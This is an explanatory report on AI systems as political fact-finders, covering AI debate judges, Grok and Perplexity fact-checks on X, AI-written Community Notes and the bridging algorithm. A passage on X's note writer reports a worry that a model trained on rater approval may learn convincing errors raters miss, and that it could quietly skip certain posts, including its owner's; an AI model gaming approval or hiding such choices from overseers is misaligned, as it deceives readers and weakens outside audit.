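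### AI judges

Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with AI. Plain GPT-4o judged 69.8% of the COVID-19 debates correctly, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, judged 70.7% correctly. Both did about as well as people. When the researchers told GPT-4o to play one of the human judges, with that person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, its accuracy rose to 77.3%. It reached 78.5% when the debaters also knew who the judge was supposed to be.

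Telling a model to adopt a person's biases made it more accurate, which is odd, and the experiment doesn't explain why. The personas also didn't make the models better stand-ins for the people they imitated. After debates, AI judges with personas agreed with the human verdicts 66.1% of the time, slightly less than the 67.9% for AI judges without them. So a panel of AI "conservatives" and "liberals" might reach good verdicts, but these results give real conservatives and liberals no reason to feel represented by it.

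The researchers used only AI judges for 184 climate claims. A single adviser made the judges more accurate when it was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Verdicts were steadier after debates, though GPT-4o's still depended partly on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first. About 80% of the claims were true, so a judge that always answered "true" would have scored about 80%, which makes raw accuracy hard to interpret.

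### What the experiments leave out

To score a judge, researchers need claims whose answers experts already accept. This excludes the disputes for which people most want a fact-finder, such as the origin of COVID-19. Rahman and colleagues instead used the belief that the virus was man-made to classify people as sceptics. An AI debate that scores well on claims about masks and droplets might do as well on the origins question, but nobody can check this by counting correct answers.

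The claims may also not have been very controversial. Before the debates, sceptical and mainstream judges were almost equally accurate, at 62% and 64%, although the researchers had selected them for their opposed beliefs. Some claims, such as whether men often produce more antibodies than women, have no obvious political side. People may find it much harder to change their minds when the answer could embarrass their party.

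No policy depended on the judges' verdicts, and none of the judges had publicly defended an answer beforehand. Wilf, by contrast, had staked money, a company and a reputation, and 15 hours of good argument did not change his mind. The experiments also measured only how well listeners judge a debate, but a political fact-finder has to deal with the people who lose it as well.

The debaters in the experiment were also copies of one model, which makes the contest fair but gives both sides the same blind spots. If the model misses an error in an influential paper, neither copy will point it out. Using different models, as the private tribunal Objection does for its panel of AI judges, would help. But models trained on much the same text may still share mistakes, in which case their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

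A better test for political disputes would let each side choose and instruct its own AI debater on a question that is still open. Researchers couldn't check the verdict against a known answer, but they could see whether it stayed the same when the speaking order changed, and whether judges with opposed beliefs moved closer together. They could also ask the losers whether they would use the same procedure again. The Rootclaim debate does fairly well on that last measure. Wilf thought the judges had made serious mistakes, but he offered to debate Miller again, and Miller declined.

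## Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers on X

X users can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and usually get an answer in about a minute from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. By comparison, the judges in the Rootclaim debate each spent about 100 hours on one question. The search company Perplexity runs a rival account that users can tag in the same way. The two bots have received well over a million such requests, many of them about politics. The people who lose these arguments never agreed to let either bot settle them.

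In the largest study so far, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with each other. But the fact-checkers agreed only about 59% of the time, so this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds.

### What happens when someone asks

A user replies to a post and tags Grok or Perplexity, which answers publicly below the question. X opened Grok to all users for this purpose in March 2025, though at busy times it now answers only paying subscribers. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found a median wait of 59 seconds for an answer.

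Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, set out to collect every English-language fact-checking request to Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025. They reported 1,671,841 requests in their February 2026 version and 1,555,275 in the latest version, from September 2026. The requests were mainly about politics, economics and current events, and made up 7.6% of everything people asked the two bots. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, classified 169,137 exchanges in many languages from Grok's first three months on X and found that 17.8% were verification requests. The two teams probably defined fact-checking differently.

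People have kept asking Grok to fact-check posts on X. Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of the English-language replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and used one of four phrases, such as "is this true". They got 47,899 queries, which implies about 8,000 a day for those four phrases alone. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) put the total that March at tens of thousands of users a day.

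Some people tag the bot to mock whoever wrote the post rather than to get an answer. Wack and Warren classified about a quarter of the queries they studied as rhetorical or as containing no question, but leaving these out barely changed their results.

Grok's answers usually reach few people, and 76.8% of the users in Bobek and colleagues' sample called on it only once. Researchers can audit these answers because they are public, unlike private chats, but few critics will come across any particular mistake. A user who objects can tag Grok again, but that produces a second answer and leaves the first unchanged.

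### Republicans ask Grok and Democrats ask Perplexity

Renault and colleagues found that users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the opposite was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people have found the same difference. The simplest explanation is that Republican-leaning accounts posted more falsehoods. A Republican might reply that the bots learned from the fact-checkers, in which case the bots' agreement with them adds little evidence.

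People also choose fact-checkers along political lines when the choice is explicit. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots, one limited mainly to left-leaning news outlets and the other to right-leaning ones. They let 293 Americans pick one after showing them examples of each bot's sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the first and Fox News and Breitbart for the second. The left-leaning bot attracted 88.8% of liberals, 75.4% of moderates and more than a third of conservatives, while the remaining 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

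A bot's political reputation can also be a poor guide to its answers. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay about research with the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, reports that Americans judged Grok's answers to contentious questions the most left-wing among the models they rated, which had been released by late summer 2025. Mantzarlis found that Grok still relied on sources that Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. A Republican who chose Grok in 2025 because Musk owned it may therefore have got much the same answers as a Democrat who used another bot to avoid him, at least until Musk changed Grok.

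The verdict sometimes depended on which bot a user asked. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one bot called the post true and the other called it false, so two people who each consulted their own party's bot would get opposite rulings on about one post in seven. The remaining third must be milder disagreements, such as "true" versus "partly true".

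### Accuracy, when the fact-checkers disagree

Renault and colleagues measured the bots' accuracy by comparing them with professional fact-checkers, who rated a sample of the same posts. The result changed a good deal between versions of the paper. The newer figures below are those cited by Wack and Warren.

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the sample | 100 | 188 |
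| Grok agreed with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers agreed with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In the earlier version, Grok and Perplexity (57.7%) both agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. In the newer version, Grok is only 1.4 points behind. Both versions cover requests from the same months of 2025, so the smaller gap doesn't show that Grok improved. The newer sample is nearly twice as large, and more than half of the change comes from the fact-checkers agreeing with each other less often in that sample. Wack and Warren also attribute the newer figure to "Grok-3", which could mean the public bot or the same model accessed directly. The newer figures are the better ones to use, but the size of the gap is not very certain, since adding 88 posts changed it this much.

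An agreement rate of 57.9% also doesn't mean that Grok was right 57.9% of the time. Suppose, for simplicity, that every verdict is either true or false, and that each fact-checker is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

For the people marking the bot to agree with each other 59.3% of the time, each must be right about 72% of the time. A bot that agreed with them 57.9% of the time would be right about 68% of the time, and a perfect bot would agree with them only 72% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, since real verdicts include middle grades and real errors overlap, but they show why this kind of test can't confirm that a bot is very accurate. Once a bot is more reliable than the people marking it, many of its apparent errors will actually be their mistakes.

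The overlap in errors is the bigger problem for a political fact-finder. If the fact-checkers share an outlook, and a bot learned from articles by people like them, it can score well by repeating their mistakes. Someone who already distrusts fact-checkers has no reason to be impressed when a bot agrees with them. It would help to recruit fact-checkers whom each party trusts and report the bot's agreement with each group separately.

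Much of the disagreement between Grok and Perplexity seems to be about how strict to be. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check 600 of Grok's verdicts. Where Perplexity reached a conclusion, it agreed with Grok on 84.2% of the posts Grok had called true and 79.8% of those Grok had called false. But of the 167 posts Grok had rated mixed, Perplexity called 100 accurate. A post that gets the main point right and a detail wrong can be "true" or "mixed" depending on the standard, and the chatbots rarely explain in a one-minute reply which standard they used.

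Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through xAI's interface for programmers did better than the public bot. Their agreement with fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. The public bot has to answer quickly and briefly, under instructions that xAI writes, and any of these constraints could explain the difference. A model's good test score may therefore not apply to the bot that people use.

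Other tests suggest that a model's accuracy depends heavily on the evidence it has. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had already rated. Letting the models search the web helped moderately, but giving them carefully selected evidence helped far more. In *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the study, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center warns that most of the claims were older than the test, so models could do worse on breaking news. It adds that results may change as companies update their models, which they have since done many times.

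### Half of the doubted posts were true

Professional fact-checkers mostly look for false claims. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of published verdicts across 39 organisations were "true". Users choose which posts Grok checks, so its record better reflects what people doubt. After excluding deleted posts and replies, the researchers had 29,294 questioned posts. Grok rated 19,042 of them true or false, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true".

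This figure depends on Grok being right, and it leaves out the posts on which Grok hedged. Of all the posts it answered, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to judge the rest. An AI model sorted Grok's answers, though it nearly always agreed with human readers when both read an answer as a clear verdict of true or false. The share hardly varied by topic, at 52.0% for politics and government and 50.8% for war and geopolitics.

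For a political fact-finder, confirming true claims is at least as useful as exposing false ones, because readers who reject all statistics they dislike are as misinformed as those who believe all rumours they like. A fact-checker that only announces falsehoods also has to choose whose to announce, and the side it corrects more often will call that bias. Grok avoids that accusation because its users choose the posts, although they too question Republicans' posts more often.

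X's other fact-checking system, Community Notes, covers few of the same posts. Volunteers write corrections, and X displays them only if raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts carried a displayed note. Contributors had also written 2,981 notes confirming that a questioned post was accurate, but X's rules don't allow such notes to be displayed. When a note did appear, it came a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. By then most of the argument may be over, and many participants will have seen only Grok's answer.

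Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes, which is slower. A working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, described in January 2026 by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, compared Community Notes activity after Grok's launch with the earlier trend. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell within three months. If Grok is drawing people away, they are replacing verdicts that require some agreement across political lines with Grok's, which don't.

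Speed also makes Grok's answers harder to check. Only 30.4% of them linked to a source or named one. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no support. A climate sceptic who doubts a sentence in an IPCC report can trace it to a chapter, a study and a reviewer's comment, but someone who loses an argument because Grok wrote that "reports confirm" the other side's claim can't examine the evidence. Grok may have found good evidence, but that person has little reason to accept the verdict other than faith in the bot.

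### People believe the bots, including when they are wrong

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a bot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew which bot had produced the verdict, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's verdicts but not to Perplexity's. This fits the split in who uses each bot, and suggests that a familiar name can reduce a fact-finder's influence with one party.

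He and colleagues tested political slant more directly, in two experiments with 705 people in total. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, from 1 to 5. They then questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again. In the first experiment, everyone used a left-leaning bot for four headlines and a right-leaning bot for the other four. In the second, each person chose one bot and kept it. Both bots ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and could search the web, and the researchers told them to cite professional fact-checkers where possible.

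The bots' politics mattered little, as people moved towards the verdict whether or not they shared the bot's leaning. The main exception was in the first experiment, where a true headline that was unwelcome to the participant gained less trust if the bot also seemed to be from the other side. False headlines showed no such effect. In a separate experiment with 1,450 Republicans, the LSE USAPP blog's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) also found AI checks promising for reducing their engagement with misinformation from their own side.

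This looks encouraging for anyone who wants opponents to accept the same findings, but people in He and colleagues' experiments also followed the bots' mistakes.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, both bots used | Change in trust, one bot chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the bot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, but the bot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, and the bot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
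| False, but the bot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a headline was true, a wrong verdict from a bot swayed people about as much as a correct one. People were somewhat better at resisting a bot that rated a false headline as true, perhaps because they had other reasons to doubt the headline. The bots still helped on average, because they were right about 80% to 91% of the time.

A bot doesn't need to be very accurate to do well on that average. If people reacted the same way to a bot that was right about only 51% of true headlines and wrong about the rest, it would still have raised their trust in those headlines on average. An experiment that measured only the average change in belief would count that bot as a success, though few people would want a fact-finder barely better than a coin toss. These participants gave little sign that they would have trusted a worse bot less, so their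 change of mind doesn't show that their trust was warranted. Nobody told them afterwards which verdicts were wrong, and X users usually aren't told either.

In *Artificial intelligence is ineffective and potentially harmful for fact checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people an early ChatGPT's verdicts on news headlines. It labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true, and its wrong labels lowered people's belief in accurate news. Current models are far better, but people using ChatGPT in 2023 had no easy way of knowing how inaccurate it was.

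People's reasons for trusting AI fact-checkers also have little to do with their track records. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, showed 291 Americans social media posts supposedly checked by either AI or human fact-checkers. Some participants saw evidence against the post, some a warning about suspicious wording and some no explanation. On average, they trusted AI and humans equally. According to *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026), a report from Penn State, where much of the team worked, this was because two stereotypes cancelled out. People assumed that machines are objective and accurate, but also that they lack human judgment. They trusted AI more to spot warning signs in a text and humans more to piece together evidence from several sources.

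The second belief is probably out of date. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, said that AI can be much better than people at sifting evidence from many sources, "despite what people think". People may therefore trust AI too little on tasks it does well and too much on tasks it does badly, and an equal average would hide both mistakes. Participants preferred any explanation to none, which is a good reason to want more of Grok's answers to name a source than the 30.4% that did.

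### Breaking news

Grok's best-known failures date from the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined its responses to an AI-generated video, viewed 6.8 million times, of a wrecked airport supposedly in Tel Aviv. Grok answered 312 questions about the video. Before a Community Note appeared under it, 31% of Grok's answers said the footage showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute, and other answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Because the answers were so inconsistent, people on opposite sides of an argument about the video could each have found support by asking repeatedly.

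Its answers improved once the note appeared, and it cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. It was also consistent when it lacked evidence. In more than 170 answers about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, it kept replying that it could not verify the claim.

Models have improved a lot since then. He et al. found that their bots, which ran on a model released later that year, were highly consistent when different people asked about the same headline. Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (January 2026) had found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time. The two tests used different claims, so we can't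 tell how much of the difference is due to progress.

Breaking news is still the hardest case, because the evidence may not exist yet. Mantzarlis lists errors by Grok about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that during the 2026 war Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated images, but at other times gave accurate answers and cited professional fact-checkers, including the Persian-language Factnameh. Even a published fact-check doesn't always help. After the British charity Full Fact debunked fake images of the Earth, it asked chatbots about them again. Grok and one version of Google's Gemini now gave the right answer, but two other versions of Gemini were still wrong.

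In these cases the bot relies on notes and fact-checks that people take longer to produce. If users stop writing notes and publishers stop paying fact-checkers because a bot answers sooner, the bot will have less to cite. The alternative is for the AI to do that research itself.

### Checks that take all night

In November 2026, Mike Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, ran a new AI agent overnight on 82 photos from X. He calls the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do" in *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026).

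One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent traced the picture to an earlier post and found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox version would not reach North American shops until June 2005. It linked to each source. For another photo, of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, it found the original picture from a film set and matched the paper in his hand, a truck's taillight and the pattern on the wall.

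A person who doubts this kind of verdict can check every step against the announcement and the original photo, so it doesn't matter much whether they trust the agent. A one-minute reply from Grok could in principle allow the same checking, but most of the replies in Wack and Warren's sample did not. The overnight delay is tolerable, since most official inquiries take much longer and a platform could post a provisional answer first and correct it in the morning.

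Caulfield gives no error rate, and he is judging his own system. He writes that the results still need human validation and that many rely on older fact-checks. The agent also couldn't read SynthID, a hidden watermark in some AI-generated images, so he added that test by hand for a few photos. He still expects that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising an AI that does most of the work. That seems plausible for photos, but if the supervisors all come from organisations that one party distrusts, the better method may not persuade that party.

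Disputes over photos are also unusually easy to settle, because there is often an original, and finding it usually ends the argument. Wack and Warren classified only 5% of the answered queries as being about the authenticity of an image or video, and 89.8% as being about the truth of a stated claim. Those claims range from a simple release date to whether immigration raised crime in Sweden, where an agent could collect many sources and still have to choose which crimes to count.

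## Community Notes written by AI and rated by people

Even a careful fact-check may not persuade people who distrust whoever made it. X tries to address this by displaying a Community Note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful, a method known as bridging. Volunteers used to write all the notes. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but only people can rate them.

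AI now writes many of the notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system, reports that X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. Bridging keeps out notes that only one side likes, whether a person or an AI wrote them. But it measures agreement rather than truth, so an accurate note can stay hidden for as long as one side rejects it.

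### What the AI does and what people do

The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) reported that X promised "Humans still in charge" when it announced the change. Outside developers can build an AI writer on Grok or any other model. The writer must first pass automated checks on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must be free of abuse. Another model must also classify enough of them as addressing the post's claim without giving an opinion, but none of the checks tests whether a note is true.

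After that, X sets a writer's daily limit based on its score, which is the share of its notes that raters found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A writer that scores 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may publish 500.

X's own AI writer follows the same rules. It works on posts that users have requested notes for or asked Grok to fact-check. Two versions of Grok research each post and draft notes, and other models discard the drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. Once a note is out, the system checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if they are poor, sometimes after only three ratings.

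People therefore make the final decision on each note, but AI chooses much of what they vote on. Although people can always write their own notes, nobody had written one for 42% of the posts with a displayed note.

In February 2026, X tried to give people a larger part in writing notes. Grok drafts a "collaborative note", and contributors rate it and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) found that the suggestions improved the notes. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% written by people alone. Half of the collaborative notes attracted five raters or fewer, while the median for human notes was 23. The posts may also have been harder or less interesting, since about three-quarters of them had no other note. Still, volunteers seem more willing to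 rate a finished note than to help write one.

### How bridging scores a note

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The algorithm then tries to explain every rating on the platform as a sum of four terms, as *Community Notes by X*, a guide to the method, describes:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

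The overall mean is the same for everyone. Leniency is higher for people who approve of most notes. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. It therefore accounts for the approval a note gets for taking the rater's side. The note's helpfulness is the approval that remains after subtracting the other terms.

The algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from the notes that person has liked and disliked, without any data on which party they support. It chooses all the numbers in the model together so that the predicted ratings fit the real ones as closely as possible. In practice, the estimated viewpoints closely match the political divide between left and right.

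According to X's documentation, the basic threshold for displaying a note has long been a helpfulness score of 0.40, though further checks can still keep a note hidden. In practice, a note also needs about ten ratings.

Suppose that the overall mean is 0.30, that nobody is unusually lenient, and that left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1. Two notes then get these ratings:

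| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who found it helpful | 90 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
| Right-wing raters who found it helpful | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of all raters who found it helpful | 90% | 85% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Result | hidden | displayed |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1 for the left and 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 for the right, which matches the ratings. Note A has five times as many supporters as Note B and a higher approval rate, but it fails because all its support comes from the left. Approval from another thousand left-wing raters would not change its score.

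A political camp can block a note much more easily than it can get one shown. If 20 more right-wing raters called Note B unhelpful, its score would drop to about 0.28 and X would hide it. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, so Note B would score somewhat below 0.55 even without those extra raters.

### A field test of AI-written notes

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to cover left, centre and right-wing outlets. Another decided whether each post needed a note and wrote the notes. It wrote no note on 29.0% of posts because it classed them as unlikely to mislead anyone, and on 6.9% because it lacked evidence.

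The system published 1,614 notes, each labelled as AI-written, on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts. These notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. The raters were ordinary contributors who used the site as usual, so they had no reason to please a researcher.

The AI's notes reached helpful status less often than the human notes (13.07% compared with 18.02%), but raters also rejected fewer of them as unhelpful (1.12% compared with 4.13%). The remaining notes in both groups received neither status.

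Part of the gap came from timing. People could write a note as soon as they saw a post, but the AI had to wait until enough users flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, people wrote 66.0% of theirs before the AI's appeared. The AI's notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and a note with few ratings gets a lower score. When Li and Bakker compared only notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, 21.58% of the AI's notes and 22.79% of the human notes succeeded. That difference could easily be due to chance, since only 405 notes were left in the comparison.

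To remove the effect of differences in who saw which note, Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI's notes now scored slightly higher than the human ones, with an average helpfulness of 0.21 against 0.18. Because each note had so few ratings, only 2.40% of the AI's notes and 1.89% of the human ones would have been displayed, and that difference was not statistically significant.

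The AI's advantage is real but small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The person rated the AI's note higher 15.8% of the time and the human's note higher 13.2% of the time. Matching the volunteers is still impressive for an AI that two researchers built from models that are now old.

Raters in every political group rated a larger share of the AI's notes helpful:

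| Raters | Rated AI notes helpful | Rated human notes helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Right-leaning raters gave the AI's notes the smallest advantage. After Li and Bakker adjusted for each rater's habits and for differences between notes, that advantage was only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.10 for the other two groups. The small advantage matters because a note needs approval from the group least inclined to favor it. One possible reason for the gap is that the AI cited Reuters, the BBC, CNN and the fact-checking site Snopes several times as often as people did, while people cited posts on X more. Li and Bakker did not test whether this difference put right-leaning raters off.

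Raters could also tick reasons for their ratings. They credited the AI's notes with good sources more often than human-written notes (58.2% against 51.2%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%). The AI's main weakness was correcting posts that didn't need it, often because it had taken a joke literally. Critics ticked "incorrect" about equally often for both kinds of notes, so raters seem to have preferred the AI's notes for their tone and sources rather than for having fewer errors. Li and Bakker did not check whether the notes were true.

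### AI writers take over

Results for all AI writers together look far more favourable. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, covered 24 AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the notes written by these accounts and 8.9% of the notes written by people. For notes about politics, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%.

Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of posts. AI writers only get posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about anything, including posts that few raters will see. In Li and Bakker's test, where people and AI wrote notes on the same posts, X displayed 18% of the human notes too. R Street's figures therefore show that AI notes can satisfy the bridging rule on political subjects fairly often, but not that AI writes twice as well as people.

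AI writers have also become much more common since R Street's seven months, when they wrote 13.9% of all displayed notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3%, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Some of the eight were probably X's, because X's own writer uses several accounts and produced about the same share a month later.

A single company now writes about half the corrections on its own platform, including any corrections of its owner's posts, which weakens one of the system's main attractions. The bridging rule would probably stop a note that openly favoured one side. But it can't show whether the AI consistently leaves certain kinds of posts alone, because raters only see the notes the AI publishes. Outsiders could look for such a pattern, since X releases the notes, the ratings, the scoring algorithm and the code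 of its AI writer. They can't check Grok's private conversations in the same way.

Another worry is that X trained one of its AI writer's two models on data about which notes people had found helpful, so the model learned to write notes that people approve of. This works well as long as raters can recognise a wrong note. If they miss a certain kind of error, training doesn't discourage it, and may even reward it if it makes notes more convincing. The chatbot experiments by He and colleagues suggest that people often do miss errors, since participants moved towards the bots' verdicts even when those were wrong. Ten volunteers who look briefly at a well-written note with two links may not do much better.

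### When agreement and truth come apart

Agreement across camps is still some evidence that a note is true, mainly because one camp usually has a reason to reject it. Suppose volunteers write 100 accurate and 100 inaccurate notes that embarrass the same party. The party's opponents would approve 90% of the accurate notes and 70% of the inaccurate ones, so their approval is weak evidence of accuracy. The party's supporters would approve 40% of the accurate notes and 10% of the inaccurate ones. If the two camps judge independently and X shows only the notes that both approve, it shows 36 accurate notes and 7 inaccurate ones. About 84% of the displayed notes are accurate, but X doesn't show the other 64 accurate notes.

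The real system seems to work roughly this way. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in *JAMA* that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. However, in *GITSEARCH*, Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) collected notes on 78,698 posts about American politics and found that raters had judged 3.57% of the notes helpful and 4.19% unhelpful, while about 92% never got a verdict. Their data end in September 2025, when AI had only just started writing notes, but notes are still rare, as Wack and Warren found for the posts that people question.

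The rule works worst when one side is wrong about something it cares about. If most raters on one side came to believe that vaccines cause autism, an accurate note would fail no matter how strong the studies were. Its score would depend on how many people held the false belief, so the note could disappear from X even if the evidence hadn't changed. The rule could also approve a note that unfairly accused a foreign government, if the accusation pleased both American parties.

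A group can also try to remove a note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy's drug use. The note reached helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the loss, but the reporters found at least 20 similar appeals.

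The public also can't tell why a hidden note failed. X labels a note "needs more ratings" whether too few people rated it or only one camp liked it. By R Street's count, about 7,000 of the roughly 22,500 AI notes in that category had too few ratings, and X's filter for one-sided support had apparently blocked the rest. The judges in the proposed science court would have had to say when there was too little evidence for a finding. X shows nothing under the post, which a reader could easily take to mean that nobody had found anything wrong.

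Notes are also slow to get a verdict. Among those that got one, R Street found a median wait of about six hours after submission, and a tenth took nearly two days or longer. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached, so each hour of delay lets a false claim spread further.

### What the defenders say

The best defence of bridging is that its failures are fairly safe. When the raters can't agree, X adds nothing to the post. A chatbot that has to answer every question will sometimes support a false claim, and people will then use its mistake in the argument. People who lose an argument because of a note also know that some of the raters who approved it usually think as they do, which is a better reason to accept a correction than anything Grok can offer.

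This defence is convincing for a system that adds corrections to some posts. It's much weaker for a fact-finder that people rely on to settle a dispute, because the questions it leaves unanswered will mostly be the ones that divide them.

Defenders also expect AI to reduce the delay and fill many of the gaps. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed per day rose by 86.0% between September 2025 and September 2026. When X's AI and somebody else both proposed a note on a post, the AI was first 60% of the time. AI notes also take less of the volunteers' time. R Street calculated that people gave 304 ratings for each AI note that X displayed, compared with 908 for each human note, although the AI probably benefits here too from choosing easier posts.

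More and better drafts will help where the problem is a shortage of writers or a partisan tone. A neutral note with a good source may persuade a camp that would have rejected an angry one, but no draft can persuade raters who reject the fact itself. AI drafting also can't speed up the voting much, because volunteers still have to see and rate each note. X could let AI raters vote as well, but then a note's approval would no longer show that the losing side's own people had accepted it.

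### Stray's equal approval

Community Notes can show no note when a post is contested, but an AI that has to answer a contested question doesn't have that option. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard for its answers called "maximum equal approval". Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, would ask people on each side of a dispute whether a proposed answer fairly represents their view, among others, rather than whether they agree with it or whether it is the answer they want. Of the answers that equal shares of each side approve, the AI should then give the one with the highest approval.

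Suppose 80% of one side and 20% of the other approve of one answer, while 45% of each side approve of another. Stray would choose the second. Taken literally, the rule would also rank an answer with 55% approval on each side above one with 80% on one side and 60% on the other, even though the latter has higher approval on both sides. Choosing the answer with the highest approval from whichever side likes it less would avoid this, and seems closer to what Stray intends.

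Stray tried out the idea by asking a small model several times whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One answer leaned towards no, another leaned towards yes, and a third set out the arguments on both sides. He expects the third to come closest to his standard, though he didn't run the survey. He thinks even the best answer to such a bitterly disputed question might win approval from only 20% of each side.

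Under his standard, an answer can be very persuasive as long as both sides think it treated them fairly. He rejects the simpler idea that a neutral AI should never change anyone's mind. A model trained to have no effect on people's opinions would have to hide good arguments from them, or even lie.

The difficulty is deciding who counts as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and he suspects that a survey could handle only three to five groups. An AI shouldn't have to defend a flat Earth whenever someone asks about geography. But if the user believed in a flat Earth, he would include the best arguments for it, hoping that the arguments for a round Earth would win. He admits that someone could manipulate the choice of sides by flooding the training data to make a fringe view look popular.

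Under bridging, Community Notes displays a note only if people from opposing camps find that particular correction worth adding. Stray's standard of equal approval instead requires that as many people as possible on each side recognise their own view in an answer. Someone can give that approval and still think the other half of the answer is nonsense.

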